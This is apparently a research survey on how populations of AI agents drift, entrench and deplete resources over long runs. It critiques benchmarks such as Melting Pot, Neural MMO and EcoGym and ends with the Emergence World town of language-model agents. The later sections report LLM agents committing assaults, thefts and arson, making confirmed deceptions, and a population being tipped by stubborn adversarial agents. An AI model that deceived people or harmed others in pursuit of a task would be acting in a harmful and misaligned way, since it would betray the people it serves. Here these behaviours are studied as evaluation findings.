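Such drift has four possible causes. Selection may favour agents with a certain habit, so that more of them stay or find imitators. In a small population, luck can have the same effect. Newcomers may copy established agents inaccurately. Finally, a committed group may press everyone else to follow its lead. The remedy depends on the cause, since changing the rewards won't stop drift caused by luck, and enlarging the population won't stop drift caused by inaccurate copying.

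The effects of turnover also need time to accumulate, which a single meeting with strangers, as in Melting Pot, does not give them.

### Splitting a change into selection and transmission

The *Price equation* divides a change in a population's average behaviour into two parts. *Selection* is the part that arises because some agents have more successors than others, and *transmission* is the part that arises because successors differ from their predecessors. According to *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Price introduced the equation in 1970 to describe gene frequencies, and researchers have since applied it to subjects as varied as vaccine escape and cultural transmission. In symbols,

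$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is an agent's behaviour, such as the amount it harvests, and $w$ is the number of successors it has in the next period, counting itself if it stays. $\Delta z$ is the average behaviour of the agent's successors minus its own. Bars mark population averages. The first term is selection, which is positive when agents that harvest more also have more successors, and the second is transmission.

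Suppose six agents harvest 10 units each and four harvest 20, an average of 14. In the next period, the six light harvesters have four successors between them and the four heavy harvesters have six. If every successor behaved like its predecessor, the average would rise to 16, so selection contributes +2. If each successor instead takes one unit less than its predecessor, transmission contributes −1 and the average rises only to 15. If each took two units less, the average would stay at 14, and an investigator who tracked only the average would miss both effects.

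The equation describes a change after the fact and can't predict the next one, which is why *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls it an accounting correspondence. The equation also groups the four causes into two terms. Luck counts as selection because the equation records which agents had successors, not why. Transmission includes inaccurate copying and any change in agents that stay, such as the behaviour changes in Emergence World's mixed population.

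Agents from outside have no predecessor, so the investigator has to count them separately. If eight agents in the next period take an average of 15 units and two outsiders take 30 each, the overall average is 18, and the outsiders account for 3 units of the increase from the previous period.

### How luck changes a group of ten

The *Moran process* is a simple model of turnover. At each step, one agent chosen at random leaves, and a copy of a randomly chosen agent takes its place. The copied agent may be the one leaving, in which case nothing changes.

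Suppose one of ten agents has a habit that doesn't affect who leaves or who gets copied. If the process runs long enough, the whole group will descend from one of the original ten. Each is equally likely to be that ancestor, so the habit has a 10 percent chance of taking over. When it does, it takes at least nine replacements, and 90 on average.

The group becomes more uniform well before then. Let diversity $D$ be the chance that two agents picked at random have different habits. After a replacement, there is a 2 percent chance that the two are a newcomer and the agent it has just copied, who are certain to match. Diversity therefore shrinks by an average of 2 percent each time:

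$$D_t = D_0\left(1-\frac{2}{N^2}\right)^t = D_0 \times 0.98^{\,t}$$

With $N = 10$ agents, diversity halves in about 34 replacements. If membership were fixed, a habit held by one agent in ten would stay at one in ten forever. If a test restored the original ten agents after every 20 replacements, the group would lose a third of its diversity before each restoration and then regain it. Resetting the map would make no difference, because this kind of drift depends only on who is in the group.

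Luck can also overrule selection. If agents with the habit are $r$ times as likely as others to be copied, the habit spreads from one agent to the whole group with probability

$$\frac{1-1/r}{1-1/r^{N}}$$

| Chance of being copied, compared with other agents | Takes over a group of 10 | Takes over a group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 5.9% | 0.0003% |
| The same | 10% | 1% |
| 10% higher | 14.8% | 9.1% |

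A habit that selection works against still takes over a group of ten agents in about one of every 17 runs, but it almost never takes over a group of a hundred. One takeover in a small test population is therefore weak evidence that selection favors the habit.

Repeated runs give better evidence if they start with the habit in five of the ten agents. A neutral habit then takes over in 50 percent of runs, and a habit with a 10 percent advantage takes over in 62 percent. With 100 runs, that gap is more than twice the standard error. If the habit started in a single agent, the rates would be 10 and 14.8 percent, a gap of only about one and a half standard errors.

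### Separating selection from biased copying

An investigator can measure the effect of copying alone by replacing agents at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used this control with twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged agents one unit for each token, or fragment of text, they produced.

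Bankrupt agents left. To create each replacement, a model with no information about the market rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the control, two random agents left each round, and the model rewrote the prompts of random agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Replacements per round | Final share of the largest founding line |
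|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 0.74 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 1.99 | 93% |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 2 | 32% |

The agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not learn. If the original twenty had stayed, their accuracy would have remained around 37 percent. Each problem was also separate, with no map or stock to carry over, so carrying over the group's membership from one problem to the next was enough to produce the drift.

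Accuracy rose by 29 points in the control, where agents were replaced at random. Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out chance, but the rewriting may tend to produce prompts that encourage longer working. If so, comparing accuracy with the first round understates the effect of selection in the token market, where accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 below the control. The same comparison may exaggerate the effect in the market with fines, where accuracy rose by 57 points but ended only 27 above the control. However, agents were replaced much less often in that market, so the rewriting had fewer chances to bias prompts there than in the control.

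Chance is a poor explanation for the takeovers. One founder's line made up the entire final population in eight of the ten token-market runs and in none of the control runs. In a Moran process with twenty agents, one line needs several hundred replacements on average to take over by chance, but the token market had only about 48 per run.

The token market didn't reward wrong answers, but accuracy fell because agents that wrote less also calculated less well, with a correlation of 0.82 between tokens and accuracy across all agents. An investigator should therefore measure behaviour that the environment doesn't reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation to track such untargeted traits during language model training. The token market had probably not finished changing by round 25, when the average agent still spent 160 units on tokens to earn 100.

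An earlier experiment lacked this control. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of twelve agents play a game in which a donor gives up part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors saw how recipients had recently treated others. After twelve rounds, six newcomers replaced the poorer half and read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, cooperation increased on average among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not among those using Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o.

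The Price equation simplifies here if each survivor counts as having two successors. Selection is the survivors' average donation minus the whole group's, and transmission is the next generation's average minus the survivors'. If donations averaged 50 percent in the group, 49 percent among survivors and 54 percent in the next generation, selection would have lowered the average by 1 percentage point and transmission would have raised it by 5. In the best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous.

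Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that biased copying drove the trends. The newcomers also knew the aim of the game and the survivors' scores, so their changes may have been attempts to improve rather than copying errors. Choosing survivors at random and hiding their scores would show whether newcomers become more generous anyway.

Small differences at the start may have mattered too. Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs, and those two had the lowest donations in the first generation, at 44 and 47 percent. The successful runs started at 50, 53 and 54 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, but the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting rates by chance one time in ten.

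These models are old, and their ranking did not last. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applied Moran selection to twelve agents and found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four models, although GPT-4o had ranked last in 2024. Populations can also drift when their mix of models changes. *CoopEval* (2026) started with equal shares of several models and shifted the population towards the better performers until three of the models, including GPT-4o, disappeared.

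If new variants keep appearing, the population may never settle on one type. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), agents tend to copy more successful peers, but each agent's model and attitude also have a 0.25 percent chance of changing at random. The population fluctuates around a typical mix. An investigator running such a test should measure how much time the population spends near each mix rather than wait for one type to take over.

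### Pressure from a committed group

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random from groups of 24 and asked each to name a letter. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. The agents remembered only their last five encounters and did not know they belonged to a larger group. Whole groups still settled on one letter, and three of the four models did so within about fifteen rounds.

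Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different letter. To overturn the convention, these agents had to make up from 2 percent of the population (about one agent in 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. Agents using Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker of two letters even without these added agents.

For most of the models, these thresholds also depend on the time horizon, because the convention had to change within 30 rounds. A smaller group that failed in 30 rounds might have succeeded in 300, so the thresholds are only upper limits on what is needed in the long run.

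Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed which letter was stronger. With a choice of M or Q, agents using Llama 3.1 showed no clear preference in their first encounter. After two failed encounters, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 percent of the time. An agent that had played Q first and then M, also failing both times, chose Q only 45 percent of the time. The bias appeared only once agents had a history, and repeated encounters amplified it until the whole group agreed.

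Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have recognised a well-known game and reproduced its usual outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the experiments also found collective bias and tipping points, and argues that these come from the interactions. Recognition of the game does not easily explain differences between two arbitrary letters, but the objection is still a good reason to repeat such tests with unfamiliar tasks before applying their thresholds elsewhere.

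Results from people cannot replace those tests. Human experiments support a tipping point of about 25 percent, far from either end of the range Flint Ashery and colleagues found for agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that conventions form in ten of twelve models, but that groups of agents develop differently from human groups after the first rounds. The option to punish others raises contributions to a common fund among people, but it lowered contributions in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible.

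A committed group can also have a lasting effect after it leaves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one of 50 agents, told it what all the others thought and asked it to choose opinion A or B. Most models fitted the same curve:

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{2}\left\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right\}$$

Here $m$ is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, $\beta$ is the strength of conformity, and $h$ is the model's own leaning towards A. With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, an agent in an evenly split group picks A 60 percent of the time. But a large group that starts almost unanimous for B stays about 97 percent B, because conformity outweighs the leaning. With $h = 0.3$, the same group eventually switches to A.

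De Marzo and colleagues confirmed this by adding agents that never changed their minds and later removing them. On one question about gender, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of the other 50, who kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues warn that small numbers of adversarial agents can tip a population, but in the gender example the stubborn agents made up 41 percent of the population.

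Replacing the members does not undo such a switch. The agents in this experiment kept no memory, so asking one for its opinion again is the same as replacing it with a newcomer that sees the others' opinions. The whole population could be replaced one agent at a time and still hold the opinion that the committed agents left behind, but a reset to an even split would erase it at once. A test for this failure must have committed agents enter and leave, then run long enough to show whether the population recovers.

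### Newcomers who inherit a history

Operators often replace the model behind an agent but keep the agent's notes, so the resulting agent is only partly new. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) studied such swaps in single agents working over several sessions. In one web-shopping test, a larger model scored about 50 points higher than a smaller one when each kept its own history. The smaller model's score rose by about 35 points when it inherited the larger model's history. The replacement models' reasoning also shifted towards that of their predecessors, although the study does not establish that this shift caused the changes in performance.

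An agent's memories can change its behaviour even when the model stays the same. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* exchanged memories between copies of agents with different assigned personalities, then gave them personality tests. Across twenty pairs, an agent given another's memories moved about 60 percent of the way towards the other's results, slightly further than when it was given the other's personality prompt. In a running world, an agent restarted with another's memory and conversation state behaved like that agent from its next turn. All twenty pairs included the same strongly authoritarian agent, so milder characters may have less influence.

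An investigator can separate these effects by saving a population partway through a run and continuing it in four ways: with nothing replaced, with new models and old notes, with old models and blank notes, and with both replaced. If a bad habit survives a change of model but disappears when the notes are blank, the notes are carrying it. If it survives when both are replaced, the other agents or the shared world may be passing it on.

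Why a good habit survives also matters. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the important question for alignment is whether a population sustains desirable behaviour as its composition changes. Agents may contribute generously because they imitate others, share expectations or hope to be treated better in return. These motives are hard to tell apart while membership is stable, but generosity based on imitation may fail as soon as several selfish newcomers arrive together. Asking agents what they expect of one another, preferably by questioning copies outside the world, can help predict which groups will keep their habits.

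### A million steps without a reset

The million-step grid world, unlike these experiments, gave the population a landscape it could damage. It is the fullest test of drift in which both the land and the population persist. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier) describes a world that started with 330 agents and 16,000 items of food on 80,000 tiles. The paper mentions a population of thousands, but its settings allow at most 1,000 agents to be alive at once. No agent lives beyond 650 steps, so one run covers more than 1,500 full lifespans.

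The agents receive no reward. Each starts with the maximum energy of 3 units. It loses 0.025 units per step and gains 1 from each item of food. An agent produces an offspring after keeping its energy above a threshold for 140 steps, and it dies after 200 steps below the threshold. Without food, full energy lasts only 120 steps, so an agent must eat at least once to reproduce. The offspring appears on its parent's tile with a slightly altered copy of the parent's neural network.

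Food grows back mainly next to other food and faster towards one edge of the map, but every empty tile also has a tiny chance of producing food without any nearby. Across the map, this adds at most four items per step, enough to keep about 160 agents alive if they could find it all. Overgrazing could therefore ruin most of the map without making recovery impossible.

Even so, only two of the five runs avoided collapse. Hamon and colleagues analysed one of them in detail, in which nearly running out of food led the population to forage more sustainably. Over shorter periods, the population boomed when food was plentiful and crashed when it ran short, as predator and prey populations do. Agents that waited beside patches of food coexisted with long-distance travellers for the rest of the run.

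To test individual restraint, Hamon and colleagues placed 50 agents from the end of the run, one at a time, in small worlds with different amounts of food. They divided each trial into periods of 20 steps and counted how often an agent ate when it had food in view. Nine of the 50 agents adjusted their eating to scarcity, more than the two or three expected by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, but the large majority showed no such adjustment.

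In the other surviving run, by contrast, the agents stripped almost all the patches and lived mostly on scattered food that appeared by itself. Travellers dominated, and sedentary foragers appeared only for short periods. The lasting restraint that followed near-exhaustion in the main analysis therefore comes from a single run.

Hamon and colleagues claim that standard episodic training could not have shown the booms and crashes, or how the population went from nearly exhausting its resources to foraging sustainably, because resets would prevent the population and its environment from shaping each other. This is true of the usual evolutionary method, which restores the environment after every generation. The shift towards sedentary foragers took about 300 full lifespans and depended on damage left by earlier generations.

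The argument is less convincing for episodic tests in general, because a boom and a crash could both occur within one long episode if agents can reproduce during it. Depletion followed by recovery can even appear across short episodes, as it did with the apple-harvesting agents that Perolat and colleagues trained, although the number of agents did not change with the food supply.

Hamon and colleagues did not run an episodic version for comparison. They also removed several things at once, including resets, rewards and competition for the highest score. In an earlier study of a similar world, which selected agents by score and used simpler networks, a single foraging strategy took over. Two strategies might therefore have coexisted in the later study because the rule for reproduction was gentler, rather than because there were no resets.

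A direct test would keep the same agents and the same rules for birth and death, but restore the food map at fixed intervals. A second version would periodically restore the original population instead of the food map. Each run takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so twenty runs of each version and twenty of the original setup would take about 20 hours.

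## Checking what existing benchmarks can show

Building a new world takes far longer than running one, so an investigator will usually prefer to start from an existing benchmark. Labels such as "persistent" or "infinite horizon" are a poor guide to what it can reveal. Five questions are more useful:

- What does a reset restore?
- How long is the horizon compared with the expected failure time?
- Do agents learn or remember anything during the test?
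- Can agents enter or leave?
- What does the score record?

The table lists answers to these questions for several benchmarks, including some recent ones. *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) is a rewrite of the 2019 online-game world. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expands the 2021 suite to more than 250 scenarios. *EcoGym* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) has language models run three kinds of simulated business.

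| Benchmark | What resets | Horizon | Learning or memory | Entry and exit | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural MMO, 2019 | Nothing, in the published training procedure | No fixed end | Policies learn during training, but agents have no memory of earlier steps | One newcomer per step, up to a cap | Average lifetime |
| Neural MMO, 2021 | The world, after each run | 1,024 or 8,192 steps | Short-term memory | Continuous arrivals or a single shared start | Lifetime, achievements or skill rating |
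| Neural MMO 2.0 | Terrain, characters and resources | One round | Depends on the entry | 128 agents as standard | Tasks completed |
| Melting Pot | Everything except trained weights | Usually 1,000 steps | Memory within the episode, but no learning | Fixed membership | Average reward of the agents under test |
| GovSim | The pool and the group | 12 rounds | Agents see past harvests and talk | Fixed membership | Survival, with over-usage reported separately |
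| EcoGym | The business, after each run | 365 days | The last 128 steps | One agent | Net worth, income or daily users |

### A persistent world with little to build up

Only the 2019 version of Neural MMO lacks a reset. In the training procedure that Suarez and colleagues published, every world below its population cap gains one agent per step, all the agents act, and the world's state advances. The software updates the agents' policies whenever it has collected enough experience.

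Yet little in this world can get worse over time. A food tile that agents have emptied has a 2.5 percent chance of growing back at each step, whatever the condition of the tiles around it. If agents stripped the whole map and then stopped eating, half the tiles would have food again after about 28 steps, and 92 percent after 100. Overgrazing can therefore starve the agents alive at the time, but it can't cause irreversible resource collapse, however long the world runs. Lasting extinction is also impossible, because the software keeps adding agents.

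The rule for newcomers also keeps selection from building up. When several separately learning groups share a world, each newcomer is equally likely to come from any of them, however well that group is doing. Suppose members of one group live for 100 steps on average and members of another for 50. The first group settles at two-thirds of the population. If each newcomer instead copied a randomly chosen living agent, the longer-lived group would tend to take over.

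The agents themselves carry almost nothing forward, since their policies respond only to what they can see at the current step. Most of what accumulates is learning, which would survive a reset anyway.

### From an endless world to rounds

By 2021, Neural MMO had standard horizons of 1,024 steps on small maps and 8,192 on large ones, or about 10 and 85 minutes of game time. Suarez and colleagues compared Neural MMO with nine other environments, and only NetHack, a single-agent game, had a longer horizon than the large maps. But most of their own experiments used the small maps and the shorter horizon.

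Studying turnover also requires a horizon that is long compared with agents' lives. Trained agents that could fight lived for an average of 57 steps on the large maps, so a run covers more than 140 lifetimes. But the standard agents all share one set of weights, so each newcomer has the same policy as the agent it replaces. Most of those lifetimes are therefore closer to repeats of earlier ones than to stages in a changing population.

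The platform's 2022 competitions attracted more than 3,500 submissions from over 1,200 users. The competitions used a safe zone that shrank during each round, pushing the survivors together. A world that shrinks on a schedule can't continue indefinitely, and fighting late in the round may be a response to the schedule rather than to earlier events.

In version 2.0, the terrain, computer-controlled characters and resources change each round. The standard competition has 128 agents. Each entrant controls eight of them, and entrants are ranked by the tasks they complete. A task might be to equip several members of a team with a full set of armour and weapons. Agents can also trade on a global market. They can accumulate far more than agents could in 2019, but they start again every round.

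The rounds could be longer without taking too much computing time. Suárez and colleagues measured about 3,000 agent steps per second on one processor core. At that speed, a world of 128 agents would take about 12 hours to run for a million steps, not counting the time the agents' networks take to choose actions. Anyone reporting a Neural MMO result should give the version and the full settings, because horizons, rewards and rules have changed so much between versions.

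### How Melting Pot builds a test

Each Melting Pot scenario combines a *substrate*, the physical setting including the map, objects and rules, with a *background population* of agents that the benchmark's designers trained in advance. The agents under test, called the *focal population*, may train in the substrate for as long as their developers like, but they don't meet the background agents until the test.

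The focal agents are the majority in *resident* scenarios, where a few strangers join them, and the minority in *visitor* scenarios. Leibo and colleagues also included *universalization* scenarios, in which copies of one focal policy control every player. These reveal populations that depend on a division of labour, since a specialist may do well among other specialists but badly among copies of itself.

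No agent learns during the test. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) follow the same rule in *RPM*, a method for training agents to cope with strangers, and do not let focal agents retrain on anything they experience in the test. This keeps the comparison fair, because every algorithm faces the same opponents.

The benchmark's name refers to immigration, but every agent in a scenario is present from the first step. In Allelopathic Harvest, berries ripen faster the more common their colour is. One visitor scenario puts four focal agents that prefer red berries among twelve background agents that usually plant green. The field still starts with equal numbers of red, green and blue plants, so the convention of planting green exists only in the background agents' fixed policies. An investigator can learn whether newcomers adapt to a convention, but not whether the convention would survive as its supporters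 left.

Most episodes in Melting Pot 2.0 last 1,000 steps, but those in Allelopathic Harvest last 2,000. Boat Race consists of eight races totaling 2,400 steps. Coins runs for at least 300 steps and can then end at random.

The main score is the focal agents' average reward over an episode. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that it is "insensitive to the distribution of rewards over players". Five focal agents that earn 100 points each get the same score as a group in which one earns 500 and the others nothing, so one agent's dominance affects the score only if it lowers the total.

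To allow comparison between scenarios, scores are rescaled so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The best agent is usually one trained on the test scenario itself to maximise its own reward. In some commons scenarios these agents fail because they are selfish, as Leibo and colleagues found in the open version of Commons Harvest. In those cases, a score of 1 means only that a population did best among those tested, and it may still be overharvesting.

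### Which Melting Pot resources can run out

Leibo and colleagues marked nine of the original 21 substrates as irreversible, though they called this a rough guide. Two are cooking games, but in the other seven, agents can destroy something or use it up. Melting Pot 2.0 added more.

| Substrate | What can run out | How it comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | Patches of apples | Only near remaining apples |
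| Territory | Blocks that pay an income to the player who claims them | Never, once a player destroys them |
| Chemistry | Energy that drives the reactions | Agents combine side products to make more |
| Factory of the Commons | Blue cubes, the raw material for apples | Never, though one machine returns the cube it uses |
| Externality Mushrooms | Edible mushrooms | New ones grow when agents eat certain kinds |
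| Clean Up | Apples, when the river is too polluted | Agents clean the river |

Factory of the Commons gives agents the simplest choice. One machine turns a cube into an apple and another cube, and a second machine turns a cube into two apples. An agent that always uses the second machine earns twice as much per cube, but soon leaves no cubes for anyone.

These substrates can reveal fast depletion. According to Agapiou and colleagues, self-interested agents trained with their main baseline algorithm don't harvest sustainably in the open version of Commons Harvest. Recovery from partial damage also fits within an episode, although apples grow back more slowly than in the experiments of Perolat and colleagues. If agents leave only one apple in a patch of six spots, all close together, and nobody touches it afterward, the patch takes about 320 steps on average to fill up again under Melting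 Pot's rules, compared with about 70 under the rules Perolat and colleagues used.

Slow depletion is much harder to see. Suppose a map has 20 equally productive patches, and the agents permanently destroy one during each 1,000-step episode. On average the loss comes halfway through, so it reduces that episode's harvest by about 2.5 percent. Each reset restores all 20 patches, so the group keeps scoring about 97.5 percent of the maximum. Without resets, the map would be bare after 20,000 steps. Counting the surviving patches would reveal the problem in the first episode, while averaging scores over a thousand more episodes would not.

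Researchers can use Melting Pot without choosing any substrate with an exhaustible stock. Qiu and colleagues tested their method on six substrates, and only Clean Up involves sharing a resource fairly. Leibo and colleagues had marked all six as reversible. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) used the same six, training agents on five and testing them on the remaining one. Two studies can't show how common this choice is, and the later one may have followed the earlier. Still, good results on Melting Pot can come from tests in which permanent depletion was impossible.

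### A long horizon with one agent

EcoGym's economies continue from day to day. In Vending, a model buys products and sets prices. In Freelance, it finds paid work and tries to avoid burning out. In Operation, it runs an online content platform. EcoGym describes the interaction as non-episodic and the horizon as effectively unbounded, but the standard test stops after 365 simulated days.

The number of decisions varies by economy. A model can take up to four actions a day in Vending, five in Freelance and one in Operation, or 1,460, 1,825 and 365 over the year. Its direct record of events holds only the most recent 128 steps, which cover about a month in Vending and Freelance and about four months in Operation. A mistake in January can still affect the business in June, when the record no longer includes it.

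Some of the failures in EcoGym build up over time. In Freelance, failed tasks raise stress, and stress above a critical level can start a downward spiral. In Operation, the number of users drifts towards zero unless the model intervenes. *EcoGym* plots the main measures day by day, and each line stops where a business failed, so an investigator can see when the failure happened as well as the final score. Three of the eleven models earned nothing in Freelance. But the main results for Freelance and Operation come from one run per model, which is too few to estimate a hazard.

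EcoGym's larger limitation is that each business has only one agent under test. That agent has no rival that can learn from it, no neighbours who share its stock and no newcomers to shut out, so EcoGym can't produce any of the four population failures. MerchantBench and single-player Vending-Bench have the same limitation. CoffeeBench and Vending-Bench Arena put competing models in one market, but the competitors stay the same throughout.

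EcoGym describes Vending-Bench's evaluation as strictly proprietary, which would make it hard for outsiders to add an agent that joins late. EcoGym's own code is open, so researchers could try placing several agents in one market, but they would first have to decide how customers choose among those agents.

### Is the omission systematic?

Three common design choices seem to make a population look more stable or more equal than it might become if it kept running, and adding more episodes doesn't correct the error. Average scores hide an agent that takes most of the reward. Frozen opponents can't respond to a new weapon or tactic by developing their own. When membership is fixed, established agents have no newcomers to exclude, and nobody's departure can change the group. Many benchmarks share these choices, so an investigator can't expect the errors to cancel out across several of them.

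Researchers have still found important long-run failures in episodic worlds. Perolat and colleagues observed a tragedy of the commons, most early GovSim groups exhausted their shared resource, and the hide-and-seek agents kept competing to outdo each other in skill through hundreds of millions of resets. In each case, either the failure developed within one episode or the learning that drove it carried over between episodes.

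Resets also provide the many samples needed to observe rare failures. Each of Melting Pot's baseline agents trained for a billion steps, or about a million episodes of 1,000 steps. A failure that occurs in one fresh world out of 10,000 would appear about 100 times in a million episodes. A single persistent world running for the same billion steps might settle into one pattern and never produce that failure.

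Other errors can make populations look less safe than they are. A known ending can encourage agents to use up a resource that they would otherwise preserve. Frozen opponents may be unable to learn to resist an exploiter, which makes the harm look more permanent than it would be if they could adapt. Some Melting Pot scenarios deliberately include background agents that overharvest or never help clean the river. These scenarios work like seeded starts in which the damage is to the membership instead of the land. A long run of well-behaved agents might never reach such a state.

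The standard tests in the table systematically miss slow depletion that each reset repairs, races in which stocks pass from one generation to the next, dominance over later arrivals, and drift caused by selection among arriving and departing agents. They don't systematically miss fast resource collapse or skill races between learners. This conclusion depends on the rules of a handful of benchmarks, and nobody has counted how many studies across the field share these gaps.

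### Missing measurements and missing rules

Some of these gaps are in the benchmark itself, while others come from what its users choose to record.

| Failure | What users could measure now | What would need new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Resource collapse | Surviving patches in Commons Harvest, or over-usage in GovSim | Damage that carries over between episodes, or food in Neural MMO that can be lost for good |
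| Arms races | Matches between policies saved at different times, or the growth of equipment in Neural MMO | Background agents that learn during the test, or equipment that successors inherit |
| Entrenched dominance | Each agent's reward over time, or monthly income in CoffeeBench | Newcomers who arrive after a leader has become established |
| Population drift | Changes in behaviour during training | Newcomers copied from survivors, or members who leave during the test |

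Leibo and colleagues already provide one of the missing measurements. They calculate how equally rewards are shared with

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |r_i^+ - r_j^+|}{2m\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i^+}$$

where $m$ is the number of agents and $r_i^+$ is agent $i$'s total reward, with negative totals counted as zero. The result is 1 if everyone earns the same. They describe the minimum as 0, but when one agent earns everything the formula gives $1/m$, so four agents can't score below 0.25. They applied it only to background agents, to see whether the focal population's arrival had affected how rewards were shared. Applying it to the focal agents as well would expose a dominant member that the average hides. Calculating it over successive parts of the episode would show whether the gap is growing, although an investigator would still have to check whether the same agent stays ahead.

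The 2021 version of Neural MMO lets users log almost anything about an agent, but it saves the data when the agent dies. An agent that is still alive when the run stops could therefore be missing from the record, and dominant agents are especially likely to survive that long. Recording the state at regular intervals avoids this problem. Version 2.0 makes that easier, because users can query the whole game state and a separate log of events, such as successful attacks.

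Adding measurements to an existing benchmark doesn't change the test, so scores remain comparable with published ones. If a designer changes the rules, they have to run the original test alongside the new one to find out what the change did.

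## Running a persistent world of language-model agents

Akkil and colleagues kept groups of language-model agents running for fifteen days in a town called Emergence World. They gave up some of the control that resets provide so that laws, debts and grudges could build up. They also released the prompts, settings and logs, so other researchers can check how much of what happened needed a long run and how much came from the set-up.

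### What each design choice costs

Each world starts with ten agents, each with a different job, such as explorer, resource strategist or community anchor. The variety gives agents reasons to deal with one another. But with only one agent per job, it's hard to separate the effect of an agent's model from that of its instructions. Some of the instructions also encourage harmful behavior. The conflict mediator is told to create conflict, including through "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist is told to take what it can.

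The town has more than 40 places, and many tools work in only one of them. Agents do research at the library, for example, so an arsonist who sets it on fire stops everyone's research for four hours. Location also makes opportunities for crime unequal, because an agent can punch or rob only someone nearby. A world whose agents stay apart will therefore look peaceful. Counting crimes per meeting would correct for this, but the published figures are totals or rates per action.

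Agents have three memory systems: an automatic record of events, a diary, and a list of their relationships. These let an agent hold a grudge after a conversation ends. Agents write their own diaries and can delete stored memories or share them with others, so their memories also change in ways the investigator doesn't control. If an agent becomes hostile, the cause may be what happened to it or how it wrote the event down.

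Agents have more than 120 tools, which let them do things the designers did not plan. Three of the tools are for punching, stealing credits and setting buildings on fire. Akkil and colleagues included these crimes to create moral dilemmas, and each tool's description says that the act is illegal or criminal. But the standard prompt also tells agents that they can restore their "influence" by physically asserting social dominance. It gives punching as an example, then adds that violence is criminal. The worlds therefore test whether agents resist a temptation that the prompt itself presents. Running a second set of worlds without that suggestion in the prompt would show how much of the violence it causes.

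Each agent has an energy level that falls constantly, and the agent dies when it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three and earn more by winning grants that their peers vote on. Every social experiment therefore also tests whether agents remember to recharge, since an agent that forgets dies just like one whose neighbours have robbed it.

Votes let agents change their world permanently, but after that the worlds can no longer be compared under identical rules. Agents in the all-Claude world passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction, so their laws differed from those of the other worlds from then on.

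The voting rule also makes dissent hard to measure. A proposal passes automatically once the proposer and six others support it, so the last three agents need not vote. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal, and 98 percent were in favour. Akkil and colleagues classify this as rubber-stamping, but the share in favour may be high partly because voting closed before opponents took part.

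Live news, weather and internet access expose agents to events that nobody scripted. All five worlds followed the same news and weather schedules, so news and weather can't explain the differences between them, although agents could search for different things online. Live feeds also make the experiment harder to repeat, because a later run will have different news. The platform lets investigators switch these feeds off.

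The five worlds ran for fifteen days each. In four of them, one model controlled all ten agents, and in the fifth, the agents used a mix of the four models. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the same broad pattern, but published figures from only one representative run of each. To limit costs, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. More expensive models, or Grok with reasoning, might have behaved differently.

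### Survival, crime and inequality

The crime figures in the table count successful punches, thefts and arsons, and come from a company post in which Akkil and colleagues first described the results. The other figures come from the paper. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality in the survivors' credits. It is 0 when all survivors hold the same amount and rises towards 1 as one agent comes to hold everything.

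| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 18 | 0.48 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 (237 in the paper) | 12 | 0.59 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 4 | No survivors |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | No survivors |

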